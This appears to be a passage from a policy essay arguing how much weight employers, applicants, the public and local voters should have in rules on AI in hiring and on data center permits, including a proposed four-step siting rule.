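Buying behavior should count for very little in deciding how AI is used in hiring, because it shows what employers want, while applicants bear most of the harm from a bad decision. Applying through an automated system isn't meaningful consent to its use if every employer nearby uses one.

The case for equal voice is much stronger here, because anyone may need a job and the rule will bind the whole state. In the Rutgers survey, very few people supported letting AI alone decide who gets a job, and about half of Americans wanted no AI involved. The first finding is a good reason for a legislature to require that a person make the decision. The second is a weaker reason to ban AI from hiring, because applicants might disagree with the general public. An applicant whose accent has put off several interviewers may prefer being assessed by software, if it works, to facing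 another manager. A legislature should survey recent applicants separately, including those who were turned down.

Some parts of the rule shouldn't depend on either group. Suppose a video-interview program misjudges people who stutter, about 1% of the population. The other 99% may like a faster answer, and almost any vote would keep the program. A right against discrimination protects people who stutter without requiring them to win a majority.

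A panel is best used on the disputed details. Members could hear from employers, software companies and applicants about what tests should measure and who should pay when one fails. Lafont's objection has little force here if the panel only advises, because elected legislators still pass the law and voters can remove them. To keep legislators from ignoring the panel, the state could require them to answer each recommendation in public. Employers could then choose among the products that meet the rule, which is the proper role for their choices.

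### A data center permit

The views conflict most sharply over data centers. Neighbors live with the noise, while the benefits of computing spread across the country and beyond. The local votes of November 2026 should carry a lot of weight in deciding whether those towns host the proposed projects. They don't settle how much computing the country should have, because most of the people who would gain or lose from that decision couldn't vote in them.

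Simply letting every town decide would also be unfair to poor towns. Rich towns can afford to refuse, so developers would go where people need the tax revenue most. A town that has just lost its main employer may sincerely want a data center. Officials shouldn't dismiss that wish, but they should consider that, as with Elster's fox, it may reflect a lack of other options.

A mixed rule could work as follows:

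1. The state sets limits on noise, water use and costs to other electricity customers. No town can waive them in exchange for money.
2. The developer publishes the project's likely effects and offers compensation, with more for the households closest to the site.
3. Residents vote on the whole offer, so that those who can't attend hearings still have a say.
4. If they refuse, the developer looks elsewhere. The state can overrule a town only if it has shown that the region needs the capacity and has no reasonable alternative site.

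The fourth step is the hardest to justify to the people who lose, but how much a refusal hurts the region depends on how many other places have refused. If only one town refuses, the region can usually build elsewhere and loses little. If every town refuses, nobody gets the computing, including residents who voted against a data center only because they expected another town to take it. The state should therefore say in advance how it will choose a site in that case, for example by sparing towns that already host a power plant or a landfill. If it waits until a town has voted, its rule will look like a punishment for that vote.
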